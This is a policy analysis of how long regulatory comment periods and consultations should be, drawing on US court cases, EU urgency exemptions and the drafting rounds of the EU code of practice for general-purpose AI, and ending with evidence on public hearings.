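In The Regulatory Review's *Does Extending a Comment Period Equal Regulatory Delay?*, Sam Batkins of the American Action Forum, a think tank, examined 361 major American rules from the government's regulatory agendas of 2006 to 2014. Agencies had extended the comment period for 88 of them. Those 88 rules took a median of 795 days from first entry in the agenda to final publication, compared with 351 days for the rest.

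Rules with extensions took more than twice as long as those without, a gap of 444 days. Batkins answers the question in his title with a "yes", but the extensions he has in mind last 30 to 60 days, and even a 60-day extension would account for less than a seventh of the gap.

Controversy must explain most of the rest. A rule that would cost an industry billions draws requests for more time, but it also draws long comments, hostile hearings and threats of litigation, which the agency would have to deal with even without an extension. Batkins himself calls extensions a symptom of delay rather than its cause, since the rules that receive them are often controversial, expensive or the subject of lawsuits.

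He also checked whether odd cases had distorted the result. Some rules appeared to have taken negative time, such as interim final rules that agencies published before listing them in the agenda. Without those 24 rules, the medians were 2.25 and 1.04 years, so the gap hardly changed.

Another of Batkins's comparisons probably gives a better estimate of how much an extension delays a rule. Rules with extensions missed their target publication date by a median of 49.5 days, and other rules by seven. The difference of about six weeks is roughly the length of an extension. This isn't a clean measure either, because agencies can revise their targets along the way, but it is consistent with an extra month for comments delaying a rule by about a month. It may be easier to save time later in the process. Batkins cites earlier research that found gaps of up to 197 days between the end of White House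 review of a final rule and the rule's publication.

His data don't show how long the initial period should be, because a rule that kept to an initial 60 days counts as unextended, just like one that kept to 30. An official who cites the 795 days as a reason to offer 30 days initially is therefore misusing the figure. Short initial periods might even lead to more extensions, because more people would ask for them.

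### The case for long periods

Supporters of longer periods point out that a sound comment takes work. Many proposals rest on technical or economic analysis, and large organisations need time to coordinate a response and approve spending on research, as Balla notes. A university group, for example, might doubt a draft's claim that a particular test detects dangerous capabilities. If it needs a week to read the draft, four weeks to run the test on several models and two weeks to get the comment approved, it will take seven weeks, which is too long for a 30-day period but fits within 60 days.

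Many useful comments involve no new research, though. The Princeton researchers who wrote to NIST about benchmarks sent findings they already had. Balla's interviewees weren't worried about short periods either, and some pointed out that people can ask for an extension or talk to officials directly. But Balla acknowledges that most of them had an agency or university perspective and couldn't represent regulated companies or health, safety and environmental groups. He proposed surveying people who had commented during periods of different lengths. An AI regulator could run this survey cheaply, since it has the email address of nearly everyone who responded.

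Defenders of long comment periods also say that short ones hurt small organisations most. This is plausible, but the evidence is testimony. Hester Peirce, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, said small and medium-sized investment advisers had told her that keeping up with existing and new rules left them no time to read proposals, let alone comment. Layne infers that if large, well-funded trade associations complained that they couldn't keep up, smaller organisations probably found it harder still.

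A longer comment period helps more when the obstacle is scheduling than when it is the amount of material. A charity whose board meets once a month can easily miss a 30-day deadline, since the meeting may fall in the first week, before anyone has read the draft. Another month won't help an adviser who has too much material to read. It is still unclear whether longer periods bring in more small organisations. Only three of Colombia's 73 responses came from civil society organisations, but the poor publicity could explain that as well as the short deadline could.

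The remaining argument is that consultations pile up. Under Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair during the Biden administration, the agency proposed 52 rules in two and a half years, against 28 and 35 under two earlier chairs. Comment periods averaged 47 days, nearly a fifth shorter than before. Another chair, Mary Schapiro, had also been very busy, but after a financial crisis and under orders from Congress. The European Commission also acknowledges that when it asked for views on its own lawmaking, people objected to overlapping consultations and repeated requests for the same information. That call for evidence was open for only four weeks, from 7 January to 4 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultation on how to make EU legislation easier* (2026).

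Consultations on AI policy also overlap, though on a smaller scale. For 18 days in the autumn of 2025, the European Commission was taking comments both on incident reports and on changes to the AI Act as a whole. The same compliance staff would often have had to write a company's responses to both.

Longer comment periods are an awkward remedy for overlapping consultations because they create more overlap. An agency that opens one consultation a month will have one open at a time if each lasts 30 days, and three if each lasts 90. The work per month stays the same, although longer periods give people more freedom to arrange it. The financial industry also complained that the comment periods for related SEC proposals did not overlap and had different deadlines, so nobody could consider the proposals side by side. For related rules, a shared deadline would help more than extra weeks on each.

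For a binding rule with technical content, 60 days seems a sensible starting point, although the evidence doesn't single out one length. It gives commenters time to run a test and get approval, and probably adds only about a month compared with 30 days. A narrow correction, or a second draft that people already know, needs less time. There is little reason to go above 90 days except that busy people want a later deadline.

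### How American courts judge length

If the statute sets no minimum comment period, it is unclear whether a judge can reject one as too short. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges to stop requiring procedures that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't contain. Layne argues that judges may still review length, because they are interpreting the Act's own words about an opportunity to participate. Judges have continued to do so, with some treating 30 days as a minimum and others asking whether people had a meaningful opportunity to comment in the circumstances.

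Agencies have lost several lawsuits over short comment periods. A federal appeals court rejected a ten-day period for a Department of Labor rule. Another rejected a 28-day period at the FCC, which normally allowed 90 days, partly because the FCC had circulated a draft of the final rule while the comment period was still open. A district court objected when the Department of the Interior allowed 30 days for comments on repealing a rule after allowing 120 on adopting it. In the last two cases, the judges had more to consider than the length of the period, because there were signs that the agency wasn't interested in the comments.

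In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule on firms that advise shareholders how to vote. It had allowed 60 days for comments on the original proposal. When it later proposed to repeal the rule, it allowed 30 days, over Thanksgiving and Christmas, and refused requests for an extension. Business groups sued in Texas and Tennessee.

The Texas judge accepted 30 days as the minimum and declined to ask whether the opportunity to comment had been meaningful, because that would mean imposing the court's own policy preferences. An appeals court later reversed the judgment on other grounds and did not address the period's length. The Tennessee judge considered the circumstances and found the SEC's choice "somewhat troubling" and the period perhaps even "frustratingly short", but lawful. The debate in 2020 had been thorough, so people's arguments "had already been assembled".

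The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, agreed in September 2024. Its majority treated 30 days as the norm unless there are extenuating circumstances, and noted that the challengers couldn't name any new argument or data they would have submitted with more time. Judge Bush dissented. He took 60 days as the norm, saw no emergency that justified less, and pointed to commenters who had asked for an extension to supply data on the economic effects. In his view, the length should depend on a rule's complexity and impact, public interest in it, and whether there is real urgency.

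Layne sides with the dissent. The majority's question is still a good one, because nobody else in this debate asked what commenters would have done with the missing weeks. Anyone who ran out of time should be able to say, two years later, what they left out. But the question has two weaknesses. The court heard only from organisations that could afford to sue, so it could not ask small firms that gave up on commenting, and nobody can describe the results of a study they had no time to do.

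Judges have also considered how related consultations overlap. In 2021 two district courts blocked a rule on immigration appeals that had a 30-day comment period. The government had proposed several related immigration rules at staggered times, and the judges held that people couldn't work out how the changes would combine. Layne wants courts to ask this routinely when an agency suddenly speeds up, and to consider how important the rule is and how the pace compares with the agency's past record. An American regulator that split its AI safety rules into five proposals with five short deadlines would risk having them blocked for the same reason. NIST's voluntary drafts wouldn't face this risk, since they aren't regulations.

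### Urgent proposals

Skipping a consultation is sometimes justified. If criminals were using a newly released model to shut down hospitals, a regulator would deserve criticism for opening a 12-week comment period. But any official under pressure can call a proposal urgent, so someone has to decide what counts as urgent.

In November 2025, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates EU institutions, dealt with complaints from civil society organisations about European Commission proposals on companies' sustainability duties, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Commission had treated all three as urgent and skipped the usual impact assessments and public consultations. Its "Better Regulation" rules for preparing laws allow this for urgent proposals but don't define urgency. The reasons the Commission gave ranged from farmers' protests to its leaders' changing priorities.

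The European Ombudsman found that the Commission had interpreted urgency broadly, had not justified it properly to the public and had not documented its departures from the rules. According to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*, the Commission's own departments got less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. The Commission published the evidence for the farm proposal only after the law had passed. The Ombudsman concluded that the shortcomings, taken together, amounted to maladministration. She didn't object to fast procedures as such, but asked the Commission to define urgency, record who had requested and granted each exemption, and explain the reasons when it publishes a proposal.

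The Commission replied in February 2026 that there had been objective reasons to hurry in all three cases. It agreed to reflect on "more transparent parameters" for urgency and to record and explain exemptions in future. Its April policy paper listed four things to consider: a shock or crisis, the consequences of not acting, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action".

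According to the paper, the Commission will in principle still publish a call for evidence for urgent proposals, describing its plans and asking for views. In exceptional cases, the commissioner responsible for better regulation can waive even this step. The Commission must then publish its analysis within three months of adopting the proposal.

Anjinho closed the cases on 23 June 2026 but was not satisfied. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), she calls the "political context" criterion too vague and worries that urgent lawmaking could become the norm. She also doubts that a call for evidence is enough, because it comes at the very beginning, when people know little about the options. She thinks they should also be able to comment on the Commission's preferred option once officials have worked it out. Three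 months may be too long to wait for the analysis if Parliament and the member states finish within a few months. The new duty to record requests for exemptions seems to cover only requests from departments, but in her three cases the requests came from the top.

Her strongest objection is to the "political context" criterion. Outsiders can check the other three criteria, for example by looking up the date of a legal deadline or the evidence of a crisis. But only the Commission's leaders, who want the proposal, can say whether the political context requires speed.

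Alberto Alemanno goes further in *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), arguing that the April paper turns a questionable practice into a permanent category, and that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, gets no say in whether a proposal is really urgent. He slightly overstates the Ombudsman's finding when he writes that the maladministration lay in the Commission creating the urgency itself, since she relied on all the shortcomings together. But his point about the Board is sound. A simple fix would be to have the Board assess urgency too.

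Exemptions from impact assessment are common. The European Parliament's research service found that 62 of the 80 ordinary legislative proposals since December 2024 had no impact assessment, according to ClientEarth (2026), an environmental law group. Some of the 62 may not have needed one, and 25 had or were going to get a shorter analysis, so the figure doesn't measure how often urgency is abused.

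Sixty civil society organisations signed an open letter against the plans in June, according to The Good Lobby's *Civil society sounds the alarm* (2026). The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, backed simpler rules in September but asked for stronger evidence and more democratic scrutiny, as reported in its *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026). At the end of August, the European Commission's *Better regulation* page still listed the guidelines of November 2021 rather than a revised version, although the new approach applies immediately according to the April paper.

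### How the EU consulted on the AI omnibus

The Commission prepared the AI omnibus of 2026, which amends the AI Act, in a similar way to the Ombudsman's three cases, though it wasn't one of them. The omnibus is part of a larger package on digital law. The 28-day call for evidence in the autumn of 2025 covered data, cookies and cybersecurity as well as AI, and included no draft text. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November, 36 days after the call closed, with a staff working document instead of an impact assessment.

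Alemanno counts digital rights among the areas in which the Commission changed course in 2025 without a standard impact assessment or public consultation. That is a little too harsh on the AI omnibus, because anyone could answer the call for evidence. People could also respond to the proposal itself, since the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023) provides for feedback both before and after the Commission adopts a text. Still, the process has the gap that worries Anjinho. Before the Commission committed itself, people could say what bothered them about the AI Act, but they couldn't comment on the changes it had chosen.

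The Commission had a real deadline, because the proposal would postpone duties for high-risk AI systems that were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a postponement after that date would have been of little use. The Commission could also say that it only learned during 2025 how late the technical standards for those duties would be. But the date had been in the AI Act since 2024, and even a six-week consultation on the actual wording in the summer of 2025 would have left the rest of the timetable unchanged.

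## Repeated short rounds: the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Instead of holding a single comment period of 30 or 90 days, a regulator can publish several drafts and allow a few weeks for comments on each. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which thirteen experts wrote with comments from about 1,000 participants, is probably the largest trial of this approach in AI policy. It is a single case, and nobody ran the same exercise with one long round for comparison. But the dates and drafts are public, so outsiders can see how long each stage took and trace passages from one draft to the next.

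The voluntary code explains how companies such as OpenAI and Google can comply with the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon.

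### A deadline set by law

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and required the code to be ready nine months later, by 2 May 2025. The duties the code covered would apply from 2 August 2025. The European Commission (2024) explained in its call for participants that it would write common rules instead if the code was inadequate.

A standard 12-week consultation would have taken almost a third of the nine months. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, planned an opening consultation and then several rounds of drafting. In each round, participants could comment at an online meeting or in writing within two weeks.

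The opening consultation began on 30 July 2024 with a six-week deadline. Ten trade associations asked for at least two more weeks because the period fell in the summer recess, according to Euronews' *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation* (2024). The AI Office extended the deadline by eight days, from 10 to 18 September, as the law firm Akin's *EU Extends Deadline to Participate in Development of General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) reports.

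People who wanted to take part in the drafting had to apply by 25 August. Nearly 1,000 attended the first online meeting on 30 September, and they could join any of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The AI Office appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs to run the groups and write the text. The appointees included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

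### Sixty days in three pieces

The dates in the table come from the Commission's notices and the drafts themselves, apart from the extended deadline in September.

| Round | Opened | Written deadline | Length | Time until the next text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | 30 July 2024 | 18 September 2024 | 50 days | 57 days |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days | 21 days |
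| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days | 55 days |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days | 102 days |

The first draft was open for comment for 14 days. The European Commission's notice, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), gives 14 November as the publication date and 28 November as the deadline, which the survey form sets at noon. Critics have often said the draft was open for only ten days. They were probably counting weekdays, since there were ten after the day of publication. Both figures are defensible, but 14 is better for comparison with other comment periods, which lawyers and officials count in calendar days.

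The three rounds on drafts lasted 60 days in total, the period that American presidents have recommended for comments on a single proposal, but each round covered a different text.

Splitting the time into several rounds lets people object to a change before it becomes final. It can also help those who work slowly. The hypothetical university group that needed seven weeks to comment would have missed the deadline for the first draft, but it could have sent its results by 15 January, 62 days after that draft appeared.

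This only works if the passage in question stays in the draft, and some were cut. The first survey asked participants to suggest a "key performance indicator" for each measure, meaning a figure that would show whether a company was complying. By the third draft, the chairs had dropped all such indicators and told participants not to expect any in the final code, so any work done on them in November was wasted.

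Participants also have to read every new draft from the start. Civil society organisations often relied on one or two people to follow the whole process, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl.

Participation seems to have fallen towards the end. A researcher, Mateus Carvalho, listed approximate numbers of survey forms in a request for documents on the website AsktheEU. General forms fell from 229 for the second draft to 158 for the third, and forms for the working group on risk assessment fell from 150 to 107, both drops of about 30%. Fatigue could explain the drops, but the third round was also eight days shorter, and some participants may have had fewer complaints left.

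The short rounds did not keep the code on schedule. The third draft, due in the week of 17 February, came out on 11 March. The Commission received the final text on 10 July, according to its announcement *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (European Commission, 2025). That was 69 days after the legal deadline and only 23 days before the duties applied. The last comments came in on 30 March, 33 days before the deadline, and the chairs took 102 days to deliver the final text. Doubling the first round to four weeks would have added two weeks, which is short compared with the 69-day delay.

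### Surveys, polls and upvoted questions

Most of the detailed input came through written surveys. The survey on the first draft is preserved in the response from ACT (2024), an association of app developers. Participants were asked to rate each measure on a four-step scale from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". They could also explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose an indicator, in up to 2,000 characters each. Each organisation could send only one response.

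This format gives the drafters comments already sorted by measure, which saves a lot of time. It also encourages people to fill boxes. ACT put almost the same paragraph about documentation into three boxes and left most of the copyright questions blank. Its form is dated 28 November at 12:21, apparently 21 minutes after the deadline.

The working groups met online. The Commission promised on its page about the first draft (reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*) that a "balanced set" of participants would be invited to speak and that everyone could put questions to the chairs. The chairs also polled participants. Participants who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory described a more restrictive format. They submitted questions beforehand on a platform called Slido, others voted for their favourites, and the AI Office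 would normally consider the top ten. They couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat, only react with emojis.

A call with hundreds of people has to limit questions somehow, but voting is a poor way to choose them when the purpose is to find problems in a draft. If one engineer has noticed that a testing requirement can't work for a certain kind of model, few others will recognise the point, and the engineer's question will lose to a popular one that the chairs have already heard.

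The meetings on the second draft were also badly timed. Written comments were due on 15 January, but the governance group met on the 16th and the copyright discussion was on the 17th, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants in those groups had to send their comments before they could hear the chairs explain the text.

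### How much the chairs had to read

The AI Office received 427 submissions in the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The shortest interval came after the first draft, when the chairs had 21 days to read the responses and publish a new version.

Thirteen people dividing 354 submissions would have had a manageable 27 or so each, but a chair who wanted to read them all would have had to get through 17 a day for three weeks, including weekends. If the average response was 3,000 words long (a guess, since one answer box held roughly 300), reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 70 hours. That would fill nearly two of the three working weeks, leaving little more than one for writing. The limit of one response per organisation made a big difference,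 since 1,000 separate responses of the same length, one from each participant, would have taken 200 hours to read.

The chairs may not have read all the written input themselves. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that outside consultants hired by the Commission reviewed or summarised it. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs acknowledged the "short timeframe" since the first round and said they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details.

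The weakest part of the timetable is the time allowed for revision after the first round. Participants could write a lot in two weeks, but the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs then had only three weeks to revise the draft, which is too short to rethink a safety code. They had 55 days after the second round, and the third draft changed much more than the second had.

### Following two safety provisions

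The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have required every provider of an advanced model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. It was one of six systemic risks in the draft, alongside cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI models, automated AI research, and large-scale manipulation. The chairs asked participants which other risks to add.

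In the second draft, the chairs added a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration" but kept discrimination on the mandatory list. In the third, they moved discrimination to that optional category, so a provider would have to consider it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

In lobby papers obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft had asked in identical wording for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional. The shared wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. The chairs gave a legal reason, that such risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, quotes this reason and replies that the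 other laws leave gaps. The chairs could have reached their view from the Act itself, which defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The companies had sent their papers to EU governments, so any influence may have come through meetings with those governments rather than through the survey.

Because there was more than one round, participants could protest the change before the final code was published. Civil society participants wrote to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, objecting that protections for fundamental rights and against child sexual abuse material had become voluntary (5Rights Foundation, *Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025). They got at most a partial concession. The final code doesn't include discrimination among the four risks that providers must always assess, but it does require them to look for other systemic risks and to consider fundamental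 rights when they do.

Under the first draft of the code, companies would have to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" of their most advanced models before releasing them. The chairs added several open questions, including how to allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry. The trade association CCIA objected that lawmakers had already rejected mandatory third-party assessment, and that few outsiders could do the work in time. According to the think tank CEPA, many academics and civil society organisations supported outside testing.

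The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes in the third draft that made it "harder for providers to self-exclude", which suggests that the second draft had made it easy for companies to avoid external evaluation. The final code kept the evaluation requirement with two exemptions, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company can skip external evaluation if its model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

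The exemption for failed searches for an assessor addresses both the chairs' question about an immature industry and CCIA's complaint about the shortage of assessors, so comments probably shaped it. Why the duty itself survived is less clear. Academics and campaigners wanted it, but several of the chairs work on AI safety and may have wanted it anyway.

So the companies got what they wanted on discrimination and lost most of the argument about external testing. Outsiders can't trace either result much further because the AI Office kept the survey responses confidential. Carvalho asked for them in December 2025. The Commission took about two months to reply in substance, and then asked him to narrow his request to 15 documents. The EU's process was much more elaborate than the American, Colombian and Australian consultations described earlier, but it was less open, since those governments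 all published the comments they received.

### Industry: too rushed and too far-reaching

CCIA objected to the first draft in *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a post on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project. It called the timeline unprecedented for such an ambitious exercise and complained that the second round would fall during the end-of-year holidays, which it did. It also pointed out that model developers made up only 4% of participants, although they know the technology best and would have to apply the code.

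The chairs largely accepted the complaint about speed. In the first draft they wrote that there had been "insufficient time" to prepare detailed proposals, and promised more detail later. They couldn't change the deadline in the Act, though the eventual delay shows that work on the code could continue past it.

The 4% figure matters less than CCIA suggests, because a consultation isn't a vote. In arguing that the process was imbalanced, CCIA also leaves out that developers had their own meetings with the chairs.

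The chairs responded to the charge that the code went beyond the Act by saying that the Act's provisions had been their main guide to what the code could cover. This general reply didn't specifically address CCIA's reasonable objection that the Act doesn't expressly require external assessment. But the Act does require companies to evaluate models using methods that reflect the state of the art, and these arguably now include independent testing. It would have helped if the chairs had made that argument in the draft.

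### Civil society: special access for model providers

The AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs in every round. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. Under the Chatham House rule, participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it, so providers could speak freely. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own and got one only after the third draft. A participant from the free-expression group Article 19 said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

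The Commission's own process page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission), states that providers were invited to dedicated workshops in addition to the meetings open to all participants. This contradicts its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

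The page also offers a better defence, that the code is mainly addressed to the providers. They have to apply it, and they know things about their models that nobody else does. The code is also voluntary, so a text that no provider would sign would have been useless. These are good reasons for separate workshops, but they don't explain why civil society had to wait until March, when the main choices were nearly settled. The March workshop would look doubtful under the English principle that consultation must come at a formative stage.

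Minutes could have reduced the imbalance. Before the first workshop, the Commission promised in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (European Commission, 2024) that all participants would get high-level minutes, and it repeated the promise in December. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said in spring 2025 that nobody had distributed any. Carvalho's later request mentions five sets of workshop minutes among the Commission's documents, so someone apparently wrote them. The request doesn't show whether participants got them in time to use them.

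The final stage may have been the most unequal. All participants could comment on the third draft, but the chairs then worked on the final text for more than three months. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access during this period. In April, the American government had also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Whatever effect these contacts had, participants in general had no further round in which to discuss changes made after the third draft.

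Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants, as Euronews (2025) reported. One of the consultants, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, but could be a political problem.

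Participants disagreed about the process. Reporters Without Borders walked out. The consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the chairs' "openness and constructive approach" in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (BEUC, 2025). Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that others praised the inclusiveness but found the speed and the technical knowledge required a barrier. These views are compatible, since the chairs could be open to input that some participants lacked the time or expertise to give.

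### Lawyers: no rules of procedure

The lawyer Martin Ebers made a different objection in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). A separate EU regulation governs how European standards bodies write technical standards for the AI Act, but only Article 56 of the Act governs how the code is written. It lets the AI Office invite stakeholders but says little about how to treat them. Ebers thinks this matters because the code, though voluntary, will influence how the Commission enforces the law.

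He overstates the case when he writes that Parliament had no input and member states no oversight. The chairs presented their work to national experts in November and December 2024 and to a working group of the European Parliament on 11 December. But these presentations gave neither group a right to be heard, and his main point is still correct. No rule fixed the length of a round, required the AI Office to publish minutes or obliged anyone to answer comments. Participants who thought the AI Office had broken a promise had no procedure to invoke.

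There seems to have been no direct official reply to Ebers, but a later dispute shows why his objection matters. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code exempts providers from keeping some information on energy use that the Act requires. The Commission answered that it could assess whether the code as a whole was adequate but could not amend it. On 19 February 2026 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain this position, according to *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (European Ombudsman) and Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). If the Commission is right, a mistake that survives the last round is hard to correct, because the chairs have finished and the Commission can't edit their text. A short comment period on the final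 version, limited to errors and conflicts with the Act, might have caught the energy-use problem.

### The code after publication

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code in August 2025. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that those three companies were among the first to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. This was a good result for a code that industry critics had called unworkable, but it doesn't show that the repeated rounds were responsible. Companies also had another reason to sign, since the Commission had promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

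The Commission enforces the AI Act rather than the code. A company that hasn't signed the code has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, a year after the duties began. In November it was still taking comments on the regulation that will govern its enforcement cases, so it is too early to know how well the code's wording will hold up in a dispute.

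The Commission again used independent chairs and successive drafts for its next AI code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, but gave participants longer to comment on the first draft. They had 37 days, from 17 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, compared with 14 for the first draft of the earlier code. The Commission also planned two drafts before the final text instead of three. Both changes address complaints about the earlier process, although a comment period again ran through Christmas.

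## Hearings, roundtables and other meetings

At a meeting, drafters can ask people what they mean and how they know it, which they can't do when reading a written comment, but many meetings leave no time for questions. At the online meetings on the EU code, hundreds of participants had to vote on which questions the chairs would answer. Whether drafters learn anything at a meeting that they couldn't have read depends mostly on who may speak and who may question the speakers.

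### The main formats

Organisers use the names of formats loosely, and some meetings mix them. The table shows the usual arrangements.

| Format | Who may speak | Who may question | Record | Can the public watch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-type hearing | The parties and their witnesses, under oath | The parties' lawyers and the presiding official | Full transcript, on which the decision must rest | Usually |
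| Legislative hearing | Witnesses whom a committee invites | Committee members | Usually a transcript or video | Usually |
| Open-microphone hearing | Anyone who signs up, for a few minutes each | Officials, who seldom do | Minutes or a transcript | Yes |
| Roundtable | Invited participants, often ten to twenty | Everyone at the table | Notes, often without names | Usually not |
| Closed forum | Invited guests | Whoever the host allows | Whatever the host decides to publish | No |
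| Online town hall | Anyone who logs in and gets a turn | Participants, often by typing | Often a recording | Yes |

The record matters most in a trial-type hearing, where officials must base the decision on the transcript and exhibits, so a company can't win the argument in a private phone call. In the other formats, officials can use what they heard, what they read and what they already believed, and outsiders will struggle to tell which of these decided the matter. Australia's eleven roundtables of 2023 averaged fewer than twenty people each, which left room for real conversation, but outsiders can't check what a particular participant said.

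### What makes a meeting inefficient

One complaint about hearings is that drafters learn few new facts per hour, because speakers repeat one another or nobody can test what they say. This is a better argument that hearings are inefficient than the usual one, that they are long.

Suppose 100 people sign up for an open-microphone hearing on an AI rule, and each gets three minutes. The speeches alone take five hours. If officials ask each speaker one question and every exchange takes two minutes, the hearing lasts eight hours and 20 minutes. A three-minute speech has about 400 words, so an official could read all 100 speeches in about two hours and 40 minutes, and could skim the repeats. Even without questions, speakers who all stay to the end spend a total of 500 hours at the hearing, nearly all of it listening.

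If 100 people speak for three minutes each and make twelve different points between them, officials hear a new point every 25 minutes on average. California's legislative committees, which have handled several AI safety bills, commonly save time by giving a few lead witnesses on each side a couple of minutes each and letting everyone else state only a name, an organisation and a position. At ten seconds each, 100 people take 17 minutes. The committee learns whether each of them supports the bill but not why, which is reasonable given how little time this takes.

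### The peanut butter hearing

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) peanut butter rule is the standard warning about how long trial-type hearings can delay a rule. In 1959 the FDA proposed a minimum share of peanuts for products sold as peanut butter. It eventually insisted on 90%, while manufacturers wanted 87%. The food law of the time let objectors demand a trial-type hearing with cross-examination. The hearing ran for about 20 weeks in 1965 and 1966 and produced a transcript of more than 7,700 pages. The FDA issued its final order in 1968, and an appeals court upheld it in 1970, eleven years after the proposal.

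The hearing itself took up less than a twentieth of those eleven years. Most of the time was spent revising the proposal beforehand and writing findings and fighting in court afterwards. But the right to a hearing probably encouraged manufacturers to hold out, since they could keep selling their existing recipes while the case went on. Other FDA rulemakings with hearings were also slow. In 1972, the law professor Robert Hamilton reviewed sixteen from the same decade and found that none took less than two years and that the average was about four.

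Cross-examination was also poorly suited to deciding whether peanut butter should have 87% or 90% peanuts, which is a judgement about where to draw a line. Cross-examination works better for drawing out facts that somebody remembers or has on file. It could help establish whether an AI developer had seen its model assist a cyber attack before releasing it, but it would do much less to settle whether companies should report incidents with one death or only those with ten.

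In the 1970s American agencies turned to written comment for most regulations. The Supreme Court made this easier in *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), holding that a law can require a "hearing" without giving anyone the right to a trial-type hearing. Congress was also giving agencies large new duties on pollution and safety. A rule on factory emissions may affect thousands of firms, which can all submit comments at the same time even though their lawyers couldn't all question every witness.

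Some scholars think agencies went too far in moving away from trial-type hearings. Aaron Nielson's *In Defense of Formal Rulemaking* (2014) argues that the peanut butter case gave these hearings a worse reputation than they deserve, and that cross-examination could expose weak evidence behind the most expensive rules. This is a reasonable argument for using cross-examination on a few disputed facts, but a poor one for spending 20 weeks on a whole rule.

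### Who speaks at public meetings

People can speak at an open-microphone hearing without a lawyer, but officials hear only from those who turn up. The best evidence on who turns up comes from local housing decisions. Many Massachusetts towns record the name and address of everyone who speaks at a planning or zoning meeting, so researchers can look the speakers up. The political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer did this for 97 cities and towns before the pandemic. The speakers were older and whiter than local voters and more likely to own their homes, and only 14% of them supported the new housing under discussion.

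Moving the meetings online during the pandemic in 2020 changed hardly anything, although many people had blamed the in-person format because a parent or shift worker can't easily spend an evening at the town hall. In *Still Muted*, Einstein, Glick and colleagues (2021) collected minutes from the same places for March to September 2020 and matched 798 speakers, who had made 1,078 comments, to the voter register. The share of white people was 13 percentage points higher among speakers than among voters in general, the share of people over 50 was 22 points higher and the share of homeowners was 25 points higher. Support for new housing was 13%.

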